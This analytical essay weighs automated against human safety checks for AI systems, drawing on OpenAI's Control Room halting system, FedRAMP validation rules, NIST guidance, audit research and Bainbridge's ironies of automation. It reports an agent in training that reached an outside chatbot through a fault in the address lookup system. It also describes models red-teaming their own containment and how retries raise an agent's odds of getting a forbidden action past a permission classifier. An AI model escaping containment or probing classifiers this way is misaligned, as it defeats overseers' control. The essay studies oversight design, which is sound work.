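OpenAI has since built much of what Fogel asked for. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the jobs running on its research models and stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training and sends the job's identification number to Control Room when it finds a serious enough problem. The next time the job requests output, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses. The delay comes from cached permissions, and OpenAI is working to remove it. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the system is working again. The halt works even if researchers haven't written a stop function into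 their own programs, according to 日本時事新聞.

OpenAI also continually tests the containment of its models by having groups of its most capable models try to reach the internet or break out of the research environment, much as a human red team would. The table shows which parts of the overall system still need a person.

| Step | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| Trying to break out of the research environment | Groups of OpenAI's own models, continually |
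| Watching for dangerous behaviour | Detectors that read a model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word, followed by AI reviewers and investigators |
| Deciding to halt a job | The monitor in some serious cases, such as a model reaching the internet; otherwise staff, after an alert |
| Cutting off the job's output | Control Room |
| Moving a model from research to staff use, and then to the public | People, after a safety review |

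Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards. Senior management can approve or reject these recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision.

An incident on 20 September 2026 shows how long people can take to respond. An agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot by using a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to examine it three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. A 35-second halt would have saved little of that time, because the 35 seconds begin when a person or the monitor orders the halt. A month earlier, OpenAI had said that for its most urgent alerts it expected staff to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If this alert was one of those,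 staff missed the limit by a wide margin.

According to OpenAI's November account, the system automatically stops a job and pages security staff when the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. This is good evidence for the argument from speed, because the slowest part of the September response came after a person had started looking. But people also paused training of the most capable models until 1 October, investigated the cause and added blocks at two independent layers, none of which an automatic halt would have done.

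All this depends on the monitor noticing the problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that a model's reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect its motives. A monitor that read only the reasoning could miss a model that reasoned innocently and acted dangerously. OpenAI's design partly addresses this because its investigators also examine the model's tool use, and its detectors examine the model's internal activity. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) also lists tests of the monitor on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. A company that bought a similar monitor and never tested it could make the same argument about speed, but with much less reason for confidence.

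### Points as an incentive

Breck and colleagues designed the ML Test Score partly to change how Google's engineers spend their time. Teams that put off testing build up "technical debt", work they will have to do later, usually with more effort. Managers find it hard to prioritize reducing this debt over building a new feature because the debt is hard to measure, and a score makes it visible. Breck and colleagues took the idea from Test Certified, an earlier ladder of software testing levels at Google, which they credit with "strong success in incentivizing teams to adopt best practices".

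One reason to reward automation in particular is that writing an automated test usually takes longer than doing the test once by hand, and most of the benefit comes later, often to colleagues who join after the author has left. A team that thinks only about its next release will do the test by hand or skip it. The extra half-point gives the team a more immediate reason to automate. FedRAMP offered a bigger reward. Companies that showed automated validation for a significant portion of its indicators, and met the pilot's other conditions, could get approval to serve federal agencies, and then priority in the next pilot.

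Counting automation as progress improves safety only if the tests that teams build for points are worth having. Critics expect teams to automate whatever is easiest. Breck and colleagues accept that any test will raise a team's section total, but reply that all 28 tests in their rubric are valuable and that work on one often makes another easier. For example, one monitoring test checks whether a model receives the same inputs in live use as in training, which requires the team to keep a sample of live traffic. For another, the team can ask people to label that sample and use the labels to check the model's predictions.

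The evidence that the incentive works is thin. Breck and colleagues report that teams adopted more tests under the earlier ladder and that ML Test Scores generally matched other impressions of the systems. They give no figures for failures before and after teams adopted the tests. They also suspected that using the lowest section total as the score might weaken the incentive, since one engineer's work often won't raise the score.

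### A flawed check that always runs

Supporters often defend an automated check that is worse than a good human reviewer but runs far more often. Whether that is a good trade depends on how long a fault lasts and how quickly it does harm. Suppose a company releases a new version of its chatbot every week, and 20 of the year's 52 releases introduce a harmful fault. An automated evaluation runs on every release and catches half of all faults. An expert reviewer catches 90% but examines only every thirteenth release, or four a year.

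If the fault causes harm immediately, for example by revealing customers' account numbers, the company has to catch it before release. The automated evaluation stops 10 of the 20 faults. The expert stops one or two, because most of the faulty releases go out without a review. To do better than the automated evaluation, the expert would have to review at least 29 of the 52 releases.

The result is different for a fault that does harm slowly and stays in the chatbot until someone removes it, such as a tendency to give poor medical advice. At each review the expert can find faults from the previous three months, so the expert catches 18 of the 20, after an average of six weeks. The automated evaluation still catches only 10, and running it again doesn't help because it will miss the same faults.

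The company would do best to keep both the automated evaluation and the expert's reviews. The evaluation would stop 10 faults before release, and the expert could later find up to nine of the rest, but would find fewer if the faults that the software misses are also hard for people to see. But under the ML Test Score, a team that has automated a test already has the full point for it, so the company would lose no points by cancelling the expert's four reviews.

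## The case that automation hollows out oversight

Critics of the bonus for automation expect companies to cancel reviews like the expert's once no points depend on them. They also argue that automation gradually changes which risks an organisation looks at, what its staff can notice, and how much outsiders believe they know. The maturity score wouldn't fall while this happened and would probably rise, since each step adds an automated check.

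Much of this argument is older than modern AI. It comes from research on auditors and on the operators of industrial plants.

### Auditing what is easy to audit

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, examined why auditing in Britain and North America had spread since the early 1980s from finance to medicine, the environment, teaching and many other areas. He traced the growth to political demands for accountability and doubted that audits could deliver what politicians expected of them.

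An auditor can't spend months watching a hospital treat patients, so they examine the procedures, records and committee minutes through which the hospital controls itself. The hospital responds by producing more of what the auditor examines. It may set up an office that satisfies auditors and leaves the medical work alone, or its staff may start to organise the medical work around what they can document. Either way, the audit report reassures ministers and the public, who can't easily tell how much the auditor would have noticed. Power called such audits "rituals of verification", and thought societies relied on them instead of using better ways to find out how an organisation is doing.

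Power later extended the argument to risk management, according to a case study of his work from the REF, the UK's national assessment of university research. Companies had to make their risk management auditable, and many practitioners came to call the result box-ticking. After the financial crisis, he argued that easily auditable risks had received more attention than difficult and complex ones. He also criticised examining each firm by itself, which ignored the risks created by connections between firms.

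Suppose a bank worries that its chatbot might reveal customers' account numbers or nudge anxious customers into loans they don't need. A script can search every reply for account numbers and produce a daily pass rate. To find the bad loan advice, people who understand lending have to read whole conversations, and they will sometimes disagree. The account-number test is easier to chart and can fill several of CNCF's boxes. When the bank sets next year's budget, the manager who wants more money for reading conversations has nothing comparable to show, so the bank's attention can drift away from loan advice even if nobody cheats. Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim at it, would make matters worse, but the loan advice can go unexamined even if the pass rate is perfectly accurate.

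### Harms missing from the benchmarks

Eighteen civil rights and civil society organisations raised a related concern in March 2026, when they commented on draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers automated benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a method of scoring the answers. It aims to make evaluations more valid, transparent and reproducible. The coalition supported that aim in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), but argued that even a well-run evaluation can miss the harms that matter most. The Alliance had tested several language models on recommending homes to buyers, and concluded that the highest-stakes decisions come at the start, when evaluators choose what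 to measure.

The coalition named several harms that evaluators could leave out:

- *Disparate treatment*: a model gives different answers to identical requests from people of different races, or of other groups that civil rights law protects.
- *Disparate impact*: a model treats everyone by the same rule, but the rule leaves one group worse off.
- *Steering* and *geographic bias*: a model directs buyers toward or away from certain neighbourhoods, for example because of their race.
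- *Proxy discrimination*: a model relies on something like income or postcode that closely tracks race.

The coalition thought the draft gave too little guidance on testing for disparate treatment and disparate impact. It wrote that steering, geographic bias and proxy discrimination had gone largely unmeasured because existing benchmarks weren't built to detect them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which signed the letter, described the missing guidance on civil rights as the coalition's primary concern (EPIC, 2026).

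In a hypothetical case, a chatbot answers 1,000 requests for a home under $400,000, half with names common among white Americans and half with names common among Black Americans. Every reply lists real homes within the budget, so the chatbot passes an accuracy test with a score of 100%. But 70% of the replies to the first group include homes near well-funded schools, compared with 40% of the replies to the second.

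Someone reading the 1,000 replies one at a time would probably pass them all too, since no single reply is wrong, so this supports the critics less than it seems to. A script that compares the two sets of replies would find the gap in seconds. Automation can therefore be very good at finding steering, once someone has decided to look for it. The coalition seems to have agreed, since it urged NIST to support new benchmarks for housing, lending, employment and other fields.

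The letter also asked for human review, red-teaming and field testing alongside the benchmarks. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's own evaluation, software scored the answers, then people audited the raw data and found hallucinations (content the model had made up) and faulty prompt templates that the scoring had missed. A prompt template is the fixed text into which test software inserts details such as a buyer's name. If a faulty template dropped the name, both groups of buyers would get the same answers and the chatbot would look fair. The letter doesn't report how many such faults the auditors found, so this is a useful anecdote but doesn't show how much automated scoring misses in general.

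### The ironies of automation

People found those faults by reading raw data, and *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives reason to think that automation makes such people harder to find. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about the operators of automated industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She noted that the engineers who design such plants often see the operator as unreliable and try to remove the operator from the system. But they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify, so the operator is left with the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

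Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and swings back and forth around the target. After only watching for a long time, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one. Yet the operator takes over when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than usual.

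Knowledge of the plant also fades, because people recall most easily what they use often. They acquire it only by trying things and seeing the results. Bainbridge noted a concern that the first people to monitor automated plants were relying on skills they had gained by running the same plants by hand, which their successors would never have had. Operators also lose track of the current situation. Those who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm has to decide at once.

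Watching the machine is no easier. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on a display where almost nothing happens. The plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, and then someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. The company installed the computer because it makes decisions faster or better than the operator, so the operator can't check them in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She added that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

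The same steps could happen in a safety team. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 chatbot conversations a month. The company gives the work to an AI grader, which forwards only the 20 conversations it is unsure about. The reviewer can now spend 50 times as long on each, and for a few months the reviews may well improve. But the reviewer no longer sees the other 980, which showed what normal behaviour looked like, and someone who joins two years later will never have seen such conversations. And because the grader forwards only what it is unsure about, the reviewer won't see a harmful conversation that it confidently marks as safe.

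Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who rely on an agent from the start may never learn the work well enough to supervise it. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop, in which later systems trained on the approvals of people who had stopped paying attention may learn that careless work is acceptable. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for a similar decline, in which reviewers first trust the machine too much, then approve by reflex and eventually lose the knowledge they need. This decline can begin long before a failure reveals it.

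It is unclear how far the comparison with industrial plants holds, partly because the time people have to act can differ. Bainbridge thought that a plant should shut down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap, and that the hard cases are systems like an aircraft in flight, which someone has to stabilise. Delaying a chatbot release for two days is much more like shutting down such a plant. A user who has to take over from a coding agent halfway through changing a live database is closer to the pilot. In auto mode, for example, Claude Code goes back to prompting its user after three blocked actions in a row, and the user may not have been following the session.

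As a remedy, Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. A safety team could similarly read a random sample of the conversations that the grader passed. That would keep reviewers in practice and show roughly how many harmful conversations the grader misses.

### Who made the decision

A company can lose track of who is responsible even if its staff keep their skills. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026) describes how organisations run AI systems, based on interviews, workshops and surveys with Swedish companies, public agencies and research institutes. Its maturity roadmap for monitoring places automated alerts and retraining triggers at level 3. But it advises organisations to move up only when they have a demonstrated need and the competence to do so, because premature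 automation can obscure accountability and undermine trust.

Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to select claims for investigation. One night, its monitoring software detects that recent claims differ from the training data, retrains the model and deploys the new version, which selects twice as many single parents. The agency's log records which version went live, when, and which threshold triggered the change, but not why the model was retrained on those particular claims, because nobody considered the question. The engineer who chose the threshold left last year, and the manager who approved the software has never looked at this model. If an analyst had retrained the model by hand, the agency could at least ask the analyst why they used those claims.

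Supporters of automation say that it leaves a better record, and they are probably right about the record of what happened. Jönsson and colleagues warn that automation can obscure who decided and why when an automatic response has no clear owner or documented criteria, both of which an organisation can supply. They recommend naming one person who answers for outcomes and another who answers for the model's behaviour, and recording the reasons for each decision. They also often favour automatic detection followed by human judgement. Their evidence is practitioners' experience, and they don't measure how often automation obscures responsibility or define when automation stops being premature.

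### Three claims and how to test them

Critics of automation often fail to separate three claims: that automated checks measure the wrong things, that they displace human judgement, and that they give outsiders false assurance. Any of these can be true without the others. A company could have excellent tests and publish honest reports while its reviewers slowly lose their skills. Another could keep its reviewers in practice and still reassure its insurer with pass rates that have little to do with safety.

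An organisation could test the claim that automated checks measure the wrong things by using a year's complaints and incidents. Experts who haven't seen its tests would pick the 20 most serious, and the organisation would count how many are of a type its automated checks look for and how many are of a type its manual checks look for. If the automated checks covered 18 and the manual ones 12, the claim would be false for that organisation. Power's argument is about drift, so it would also help to repeat the count over several years. If the organisation still covered hard-to-score harms after automating, that would be evidence against him.

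To test the claim about human judgement, researchers could switch off the AI grader and give the same 50 difficult cases to reviewers who have spent two years working behind it and to similar reviewers who have read everything themselves. If both groups found about as many of the harmful cases, the first group would not have lost much skill. Both groups would need the same information, because a reviewer can look ineffective when the interface hides the evidence, as Jarmak points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). To test the accountability argument, an outsider could pick 20 automatic decisions at random and ask who was responsible for each and why the rule existed. If the organisation could answer correctly from documents written at the time, that would show it had not lost accountability.

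To test whether automated checks give outsiders false assurance, researchers could show underwriters a description of a company's checks and ask how many of 100 unsafe cases those checks would miss. If the underwriters guessed 5 when the measured miss rate was 20%, the description would have misled them. A second group of underwriters should see a description of manual checks with the same miss rate, so that researchers can tell whether automation misled the first group or underwriters are simply too optimistic about safety checks of any kind.

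### Manual oversight can be a ritual too

Defenders of automation can reply that human checks can also be perfunctory. The auditors Power wrote about in 1997 were people with checklists. Bainbridge noted that plants often made operators keep a written log so that they would pay attention, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes the same problem with AI agents, whose users may keep reviewing and approving actions while paying only superficial attention to the details that need judgement. Claude Code's users accepted 93% of its permission prompts. Even a careful reviewer may have no effect. Jarmak distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, in which a reviewer can record a rejection but the software can still proceed.

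This reply considerably weakens the claim that automated checks measure the wrong things, because a manual checklist can be just as narrow as a script. But people can also notice problems they weren't told to look for. Someone who reads a conversation to look for account numbers may notice the bad loan advice, and some of OpenAI's testers felt the GPT-4o update was slightly off even though the company had no test for sycophancy. Reviewers lose this advantage if they stop reading the conversations.

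The claim that automation displaces human judgement fails only where reviewers had already stopped exercising it. A classifier takes nothing away from staff who were approving everything unread, but a company that cancels four careful expert reviews loses real judgement, even if reviews at other companies are empty. Automation may also have caused some of the inattention that classifiers are brought in to solve. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who stop paying close attention because agents repeatedly ask for approval and produce more output than the users can meaningfully review.

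A reviewer's signature can falsely reassure an insurer as easily as a dashboard can. That is a good reason not to trust manual checks by default, but it doesn't justify the ML Test Score's giving automated checks twice as many points. If either kind of check can be an empty ritual, knowing which kind a company uses is weak evidence about its safety. A director still has to ask how many unsafe actions get through, whether a person or a classifier approves the risky ones.

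## The case for crediting automation only after it has been tested

A maturity framework could build the director's question into its scoring. A safety check would earn points for the unsafe cases it demonstrably stops, whether a person or a machine does the work. The expert who reviews four chatbot releases a year would earn credit for finding real faults. A script that runs on every release would also earn credit, once someone has planted faults and counted how many it finds. An untested script would earn little or nothing, however often it runs.

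Crediting automation only after it has been tested would preserve its supporters' best argument, that a check that examines more cases can stop more unsafe ones. It would also penalize checks that are empty rituals, as critics want, including those done by people. However, someone has to test the checks, and the US government's cloud security scheme shows what that involves.

### How FedRAMP checks the checks

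FedRAMP 20x is the approval scheme that grew out of the April 2025 draft on automated validation. During its second pilot phase, from November 2025 to March 2026, FedRAMP set rules for the validation itself. *Persistent Validation and Assessment* required companies to check their servers, databases and other machine-based resources against the security indicators at least every seven days, or every three days at the higher of the pilot's two security levels. Companies had to check everything else, such as procedures that staff carry out, at least every three months.

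FedRAMP's pilot rules also required a company to treat a failure of its validation process as a vulnerability, and to track and fix it as it would an unpatched server. Suppose a script confirms every three days that a company's file storage is closed to the public. The script crashes in March, but the dashboard keeps showing the last green result, and nobody notices until May. The company would keep its ticks on CNCF's checklist throughout, but the pilot rules would count a vulnerability from the day the script crashed, even if the storage was closed the whole time.

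Outside assessors then had to test the "effectiveness, completeness, and integrity" of both the automated and the human validation processes. An assessor might ask whether the storage script detects a folder opened to the public (effectiveness), whether it checks every folder (completeness) and whether anyone could edit its results (integrity). Assessors could rely on screenshots only to judge the process that produced them, and they couldn't accept a written procedure as sufficient proof that staff follow it.

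FedRAMP received 14 qualifying submissions in this phase. In its recap of the pilot, FedRAMP (2026) reported that reviews went much faster when the company had clearly defined what would count as a failed validation and when the assessor had read the validation code. It also reported that assessors weren't sure how deep or broad their testing should be. That is a serious gap, because one assessor could plant 50 open folders and another could read the script for ten minutes, and both could say they had tested the script's effectiveness. The recap is FedRAMP's view of its own pilot, and it gives no figures on whether the approved services had fewer security failures.

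### What changed when the pilot ended

In June 2026 FedRAMP published its Consolidated Rules for 2026 and opened 20x to cloud companies generally (FedRAMP, *Propelling Change*, 2026). The old Low, Moderate and High levels became Classes B, C and D. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) describes a new Class A for companies working towards a higher class. FedRAMP kept most of the 20x pilot's approach to validation but rewrote the part about assessors.

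| | Second pilot phase | 2026 rules for 20x |
|---|---|---|
| Validating machine-based resources | Every 7 or 3 days, depending on the level | Every 7 days for Class B and every 3 days for Class C |
| Validating everything else | Every 3 months | Every 3 months |
| A failure of the checking process | Counts as a vulnerability | Counts as a vulnerability |
| What assessors must test | The effectiveness, completeness and integrity of automated and human validation processes | Whether security measures match the company's documents and have the intended outcome |
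| Evidence about the automation | Comes from the assessor's tests | The company must verify that its automation is "accurate and sufficient", or that it isn't needed |

FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) contains the intervals and the rule on failures, and it now also covers companies on FedRAMP's older approval path. It becomes mandatory on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until March 2027. FedRAMP has also broadened what counts as a failure, so if a control changes and a company's security record still describes the old version, that description is itself a vulnerability.

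The assessors' duties are harder to compare. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) no longer contains the three-part test of the validation processes. Assessors must instead examine each security measure at a technical level to establish that it works. FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) gives the company the explicit duty to show that the automation is accurate. However, an independent assessor must still review how the company has followed each applicable rule, and FedRAMP tells assessors that 20x assessments cover the indicators "and their validation systems". An assessor who takes that guidance seriously will probably do much the same work as in the pilot, but the 2026 rules leave assessors more room to do less.

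The option of showing that automation "isn't needed" fits the view that only results should count, but FedRAMP doesn't apply that view everywhere. According to FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026), the program reworded most of its indicators as outcomes when it cut the list from 60 to 46. But in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026), one indicator still calls for automated testing of changes throughout deployment, and another for managing accounts "using automation". A company that did either job flawlessly by hand would still have to explain why it didn't meet the indicator.

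FedRAMP doesn't require a miss rate either. In its own example of good evidence, a company verifies that a firewall's blocking rules are in place, then validates that the firewall blocks traffic, for instance by showing how much it blocked and how much it let through. This is better than a screenshot of the settings, but it doesn't show how much of the traffic that got through should have been blocked. To find that out, the company could send 200 forbidden connections from outside and count how many get through.

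### Guidance on testing AI evaluations

FedRAMP's indicators cover things like network traffic and user accounts. The closest US guidance on automated evaluations of AI models is NIST AI 800-2, the draft that the civil rights coalition commented on. NIST released it in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March, but doesn't appear to have published a final version by early December. Its practices are voluntary and focus on measuring what models can do, although NIST thinks many also apply to other behaviour.

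Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through the practices in turn. For a bank that wants to know whether its chatbot leaks account numbers, they would mean roughly the following:

- **Before the test:** The bank defines what it wants to learn and chooses test cases that measure it. "How often does the chatbot give an account number to someone who hasn't proved their identity?" is precise enough, while "Is the chatbot safe?" isn't.
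- **During the test:** It makes the conversations resemble real ones, records settings such as the number of attempts per question, tracks the results and looks for bugs in the test.
- **After the test:** It reports the statistical uncertainty, shares details that let others examine the work, and claims no more than the results support.

The Princeton researchers mainly criticized the draft for giving too little attention to reliability. They had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, repeating each task five times. The same AI agent often succeeded on one attempt and failed on the next under identical conditions. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary, and newer models may do better. But their distinction between two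 kinds of failure matters for any check that relies on an AI model.

Suppose two permission classifiers each miss 10 of 50 unsafe actions, so a single test run gives both a miss rate of 20%. The first misses the same ten every time, and all ten are database deletions. The company can remove those misses by requiring a person to approve database deletions. The second misses a different ten on each run, so the company can't single out a category for human approval. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of getting past the second classifier, an agent that tries a forbidden action up to five times will succeed about two times in three. A limit of three attempts, like the one in Claude Code's auto mode, lowers that to just under half.

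The researchers also wanted evaluators to report how severe failures are. An accuracy score penalizes an agent equally for returning an answer in the wrong format and for deleting a live database.

In July 2026, Singapore's AI safety institute published more direct advice on automated scoring, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network consists of the European Union and nine countries, including the US, the UK and Japan. The paper recommends comparing automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample, and calls this one of the most important differences in procedure when an evaluator moves from human to automated grading. It also says evaluators should decide explicitly whether to automate grading at all, because automating creates pressure to measure whatever a machine can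 score easily. Power makes a similar argument about auditors, but this one comes from government bodies that recommend automated evaluation.

The network's members see automated evaluation as a baseline or screening tool that evaluators should combine with periodic human review. They also recommend keeping logs from both the AI grader and the tested model, and reading transcripts, especially those of failed or odd runs. Following this advice would also help keep reviewers in practice.

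The document leaves out much of what an AI safety team does, including red-teaming, tests of AI agents, and "propensity" evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as sycophantically. Its advice to compare machine scores with human ones is easy enough to apply to this other work, but an insurer couldn't treat the document as a standard for safety checks in general.

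### A scoring rule that counts results

A simple formula shows what it would mean to score a check by its effect. It is an illustration and doesn't come from any of the frameworks:

credit = share of cases covered × share of unsafe cases caught × share of alerts acted on

Suppose a bank's AI agents propose 1,000 unsafe changes to its software in a year. An automated gate checks 95% of changes and flags 60% of the unsafe ones it checks, but engineers override half of its correct alerts. Human reviewers examine only 20% of changes, but they recognise 90% of the unsafe ones they examine, and engineers nearly always accept their objections.

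| Check | Covered | Caught | Acted on | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated gate | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.285 |
| Manual review | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.171 |
| Same gate, but engineers act on only a fifth of its alerts | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.114 |

If unsafe changes are as likely as others to be examined, the gate stops 285 of the 1,000 and the reviewers stop 171. The gate deserves more credit, even though the reviewers are better at recognising danger. But if engineers act on only a fifth of its alerts, the gate stops 114, and the reviewers deserve more credit. The two checks stop the same number when engineers act on 30% of the alerts. The ML Test Score would give the gate a full point and the reviewers half a point in all these cases.

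If the bank added the shares instead of multiplying them, the gate and the reviewers would tie at 2.05. A gate that engineers always overrode would score 1.55 even though it stopped nothing, whereas multiplying gives it zero. SANS's caps similarly prevent a high score in one pillar from fully making up for a low one in another.

The third share has to be the share of correct alerts that engineers act on. If only a quarter of a gate's alerts are correct, engineers who act on a quarter of all alerts might be ignoring most of the correct ones or acting on every one of them. The bank can't tell which from the overall figure, so it would have to plant some unsafe changes or investigate a sample of dismissed alerts.

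The formula also has no penalty for false alarms. A gate that blocked every change, with no way to override it, would score a perfect 1 even though the bank could no longer update its software. A usable rule would need to set a maximum false alarm rate.

These counts also leave out severity. Suppose someone rates each unsafe change from 0 to 10, as Anthropic did for its flagged sessions. If the 285 changes that the gate stops average 2 and the 171 that the reviewers stop average 7, the totals are 570 and 1,197, so the reviewers have prevented about twice as much harm. FedRAMP builds severity into its deadlines. It expects a Class C company to reduce the risk from a vulnerability within two days if the flaw could have the gravest effects on an agency, is reachable from the internet and is likely to be exploited. The company has 192 days for a minor flaw that attackers are unlikely to exploit.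 A framework could similarly count an alert as acted on only if staff dealt with it within a deadline based on its severity.

Finally, the formula scores each check separately, so it doesn't measure what a second check adds. If the gate and the reviewers make unrelated mistakes, together they stop about 407 of the 1,000 unsafe changes. If the reviewers find only changes that the gate would have stopped, the total stays at 285. The same problem arises when a company adds a second AI grader built on the same model as the first, since the two may make the same mistakes. The company should measure the combined result on the same set of cases before claiming credit for both.

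### What testing a check costs

The bank has to measure the 60% catch rate in the example. If it tries the gate on 50 changes that it knows to be unsafe and the gate catches 30, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 72%. To narrow the uncertainty to about five percentage points either way, the bank needs roughly 370 unsafe changes. If 2% of its changes are unsafe and it finds them by reading changes at random, it has to read about 18,500, which takes more than 300 hours at a minute each.

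Planting invented faults takes much less work, but they may be easier to spot than real ones. A bank could use planted faults for regular tests and save the more laborious reading for an occasional comparison. Statistical methods can also correct for a grader's errors by combining a few human judgements with many machine scores.

Independent testing adds to the cost. FedRAMP acknowledges that its new rules expand the scope of an assessment "considerably", since assessors must now cover every applicable rule, though it expects most rules to be quick to assess. Classes B, C and D need an independent assessment every year, while Class A can choose whether to have one. FedRAMP also lets companies and assessors use representative samples. The international network recognises that outside evaluators often have tight budgets, but does not say which practices they should prioritise.

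These costs could distort a maturity score. A large company can afford 370 labelled cases for each of its checks, while a start-up with a good check might have only 20. Some harms are also so rare that nobody has many real examples. If untested checks earned no credit, companies might stop looking for rare harms and concentrate on those that are easy to test for, the drift that Power warned about.

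A framework can reduce this problem by requiring less evidence when the stakes are lower and by giving some credit to untested checks, as Naik and colleagues' model does with its first two stripes. For a rare and catastrophic harm, a company could describe its check, run the few realistic exercises it can design, and disclose that the miss rate is unknown. This would earn less credit than a measured result but more than no check.

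### Who holds the answers

A company usually knows its own systems best and can most easily assemble test cases with known answers, but it also benefits from a high score. Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* observes that FedRAMP now largely expects companies to define and justify their own security methods. A company can therefore choose a method that suits its service, but a careless or dishonest one can choose a test it will pass, unless the assessor objects.

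FedRAMP relies on assessors for that. They may advise a company on how to improve its testing, as long as the advice doesn't compromise their objectivity, and they have to report disagreements openly. But an assessor who helped design a test may later be reluctant to call it inadequate.

Alternatively, an outside body could keep the test cases secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports on a voluntary NIST programme that tests AI models on data their developers haven't seen. NIST warned against reading too much into early results, because the first version has few datasets and tasks. The programme tests models, but a similar one could test safety checks. A company would submit its classifier, and the outside body would run it on hidden cases and report back its miss rate and false alarm rate. This would work best for harms that look much the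 same everywhere, such as leaked passwords. It would be much harder for an outside body to build good cases for one bank's loan advice.

A test's answer key can also be wrong. The Princeton researchers found grading errors in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, that marked solved tasks as failures and so made agents look overconfident. When they removed the faulty tasks, nearly all the agents scored better on predicting their own success. In a safety test, suppose 5 of 50 cases marked "unsafe" are really harmless. A check that judged every case correctly would appear to miss 10% of the unsafe cases, and its owner could reach a perfect score only by making it flag the five harmless ones. Where experts disagree, as they might about loan advice, it would be more honest to report both how often they agree with each other and how often the check agrees with them.

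### Gaming the new score

Companies could game a score based on measured results, just as they can with checkboxes. Suppose the bank's engineers get hold of the 50 test cases and write a rule for each. The gate now catches all 50 and its credit rises from 0.285 to 0.475, but it may still catch only 60% of new unsafe changes.

Researchers' standard defence against this is to hold back some of the test cases. The international network advises evaluators to adjust their methods on one set of cases and report results from another that they haven't looked at, typically 20% to 30% of the total. It also suggests keeping questions or answers private. If the bank's engineers never see the hidden cases, they can do well on them only by building a gate that recognises unsafe changes in general, or at least changes like the hidden ones. The protection weakens with use, because the engineers can learn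 something about the hidden cases from each published result, so someone has to keep writing new ones.

The formula blocks one easy trick, which is to have the gate raise only the most obvious alerts so that engineers act on a larger share of them. If the share acted on rose from 50% to 90% but the share caught fell from 60% to 30%, the credit would drop to about 0.257. The bank could still count an alert as acted on when an engineer merely clicks "acknowledge", or raise its coverage by deciding that some kinds of change no longer count as cases. An assessor would therefore have to check the definitions as well as the numbers.

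Real incidents provide a test that a bank can't write for itself. Suppose a bank reports that its chatbot filter catches 95% of harmful replies, and the filter stopped 190 last year. About ten should have reached customers. If customers complain about 60 replies that really were harmful, the reported figure is too high. If they complain about only three, the bank learns much less, because people who receive bad loan advice often don't know it.

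## Whether AI graders judge safety correctly

Complaints reach a bank late and miss much of the harm, so a bank that wants to know this week how often its chatbot gives harmful replies will probably have a language model grade the replies. Researchers compared many such AI graders with human labels in 2026, and their results ranged from barely better than chance to 95% agreement. Much of that variation comes from which outputs the researchers chose to test and how they summarised the errors.

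### From prompt to verdict

An AI grader is given a prompt that contains the output to judge and the rules for judging it. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) includes its grading prompt in full. The study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge email replies from AI office assistants that remember earlier tasks. The prompt defines five types of violation, such as giving one person's details to another or making a commitment without authority, and lists things to ignore, such as typos. The grader has to give a short reason and then the word "safe" or "unsafe" in a fixed format, so that software can read the verdict.

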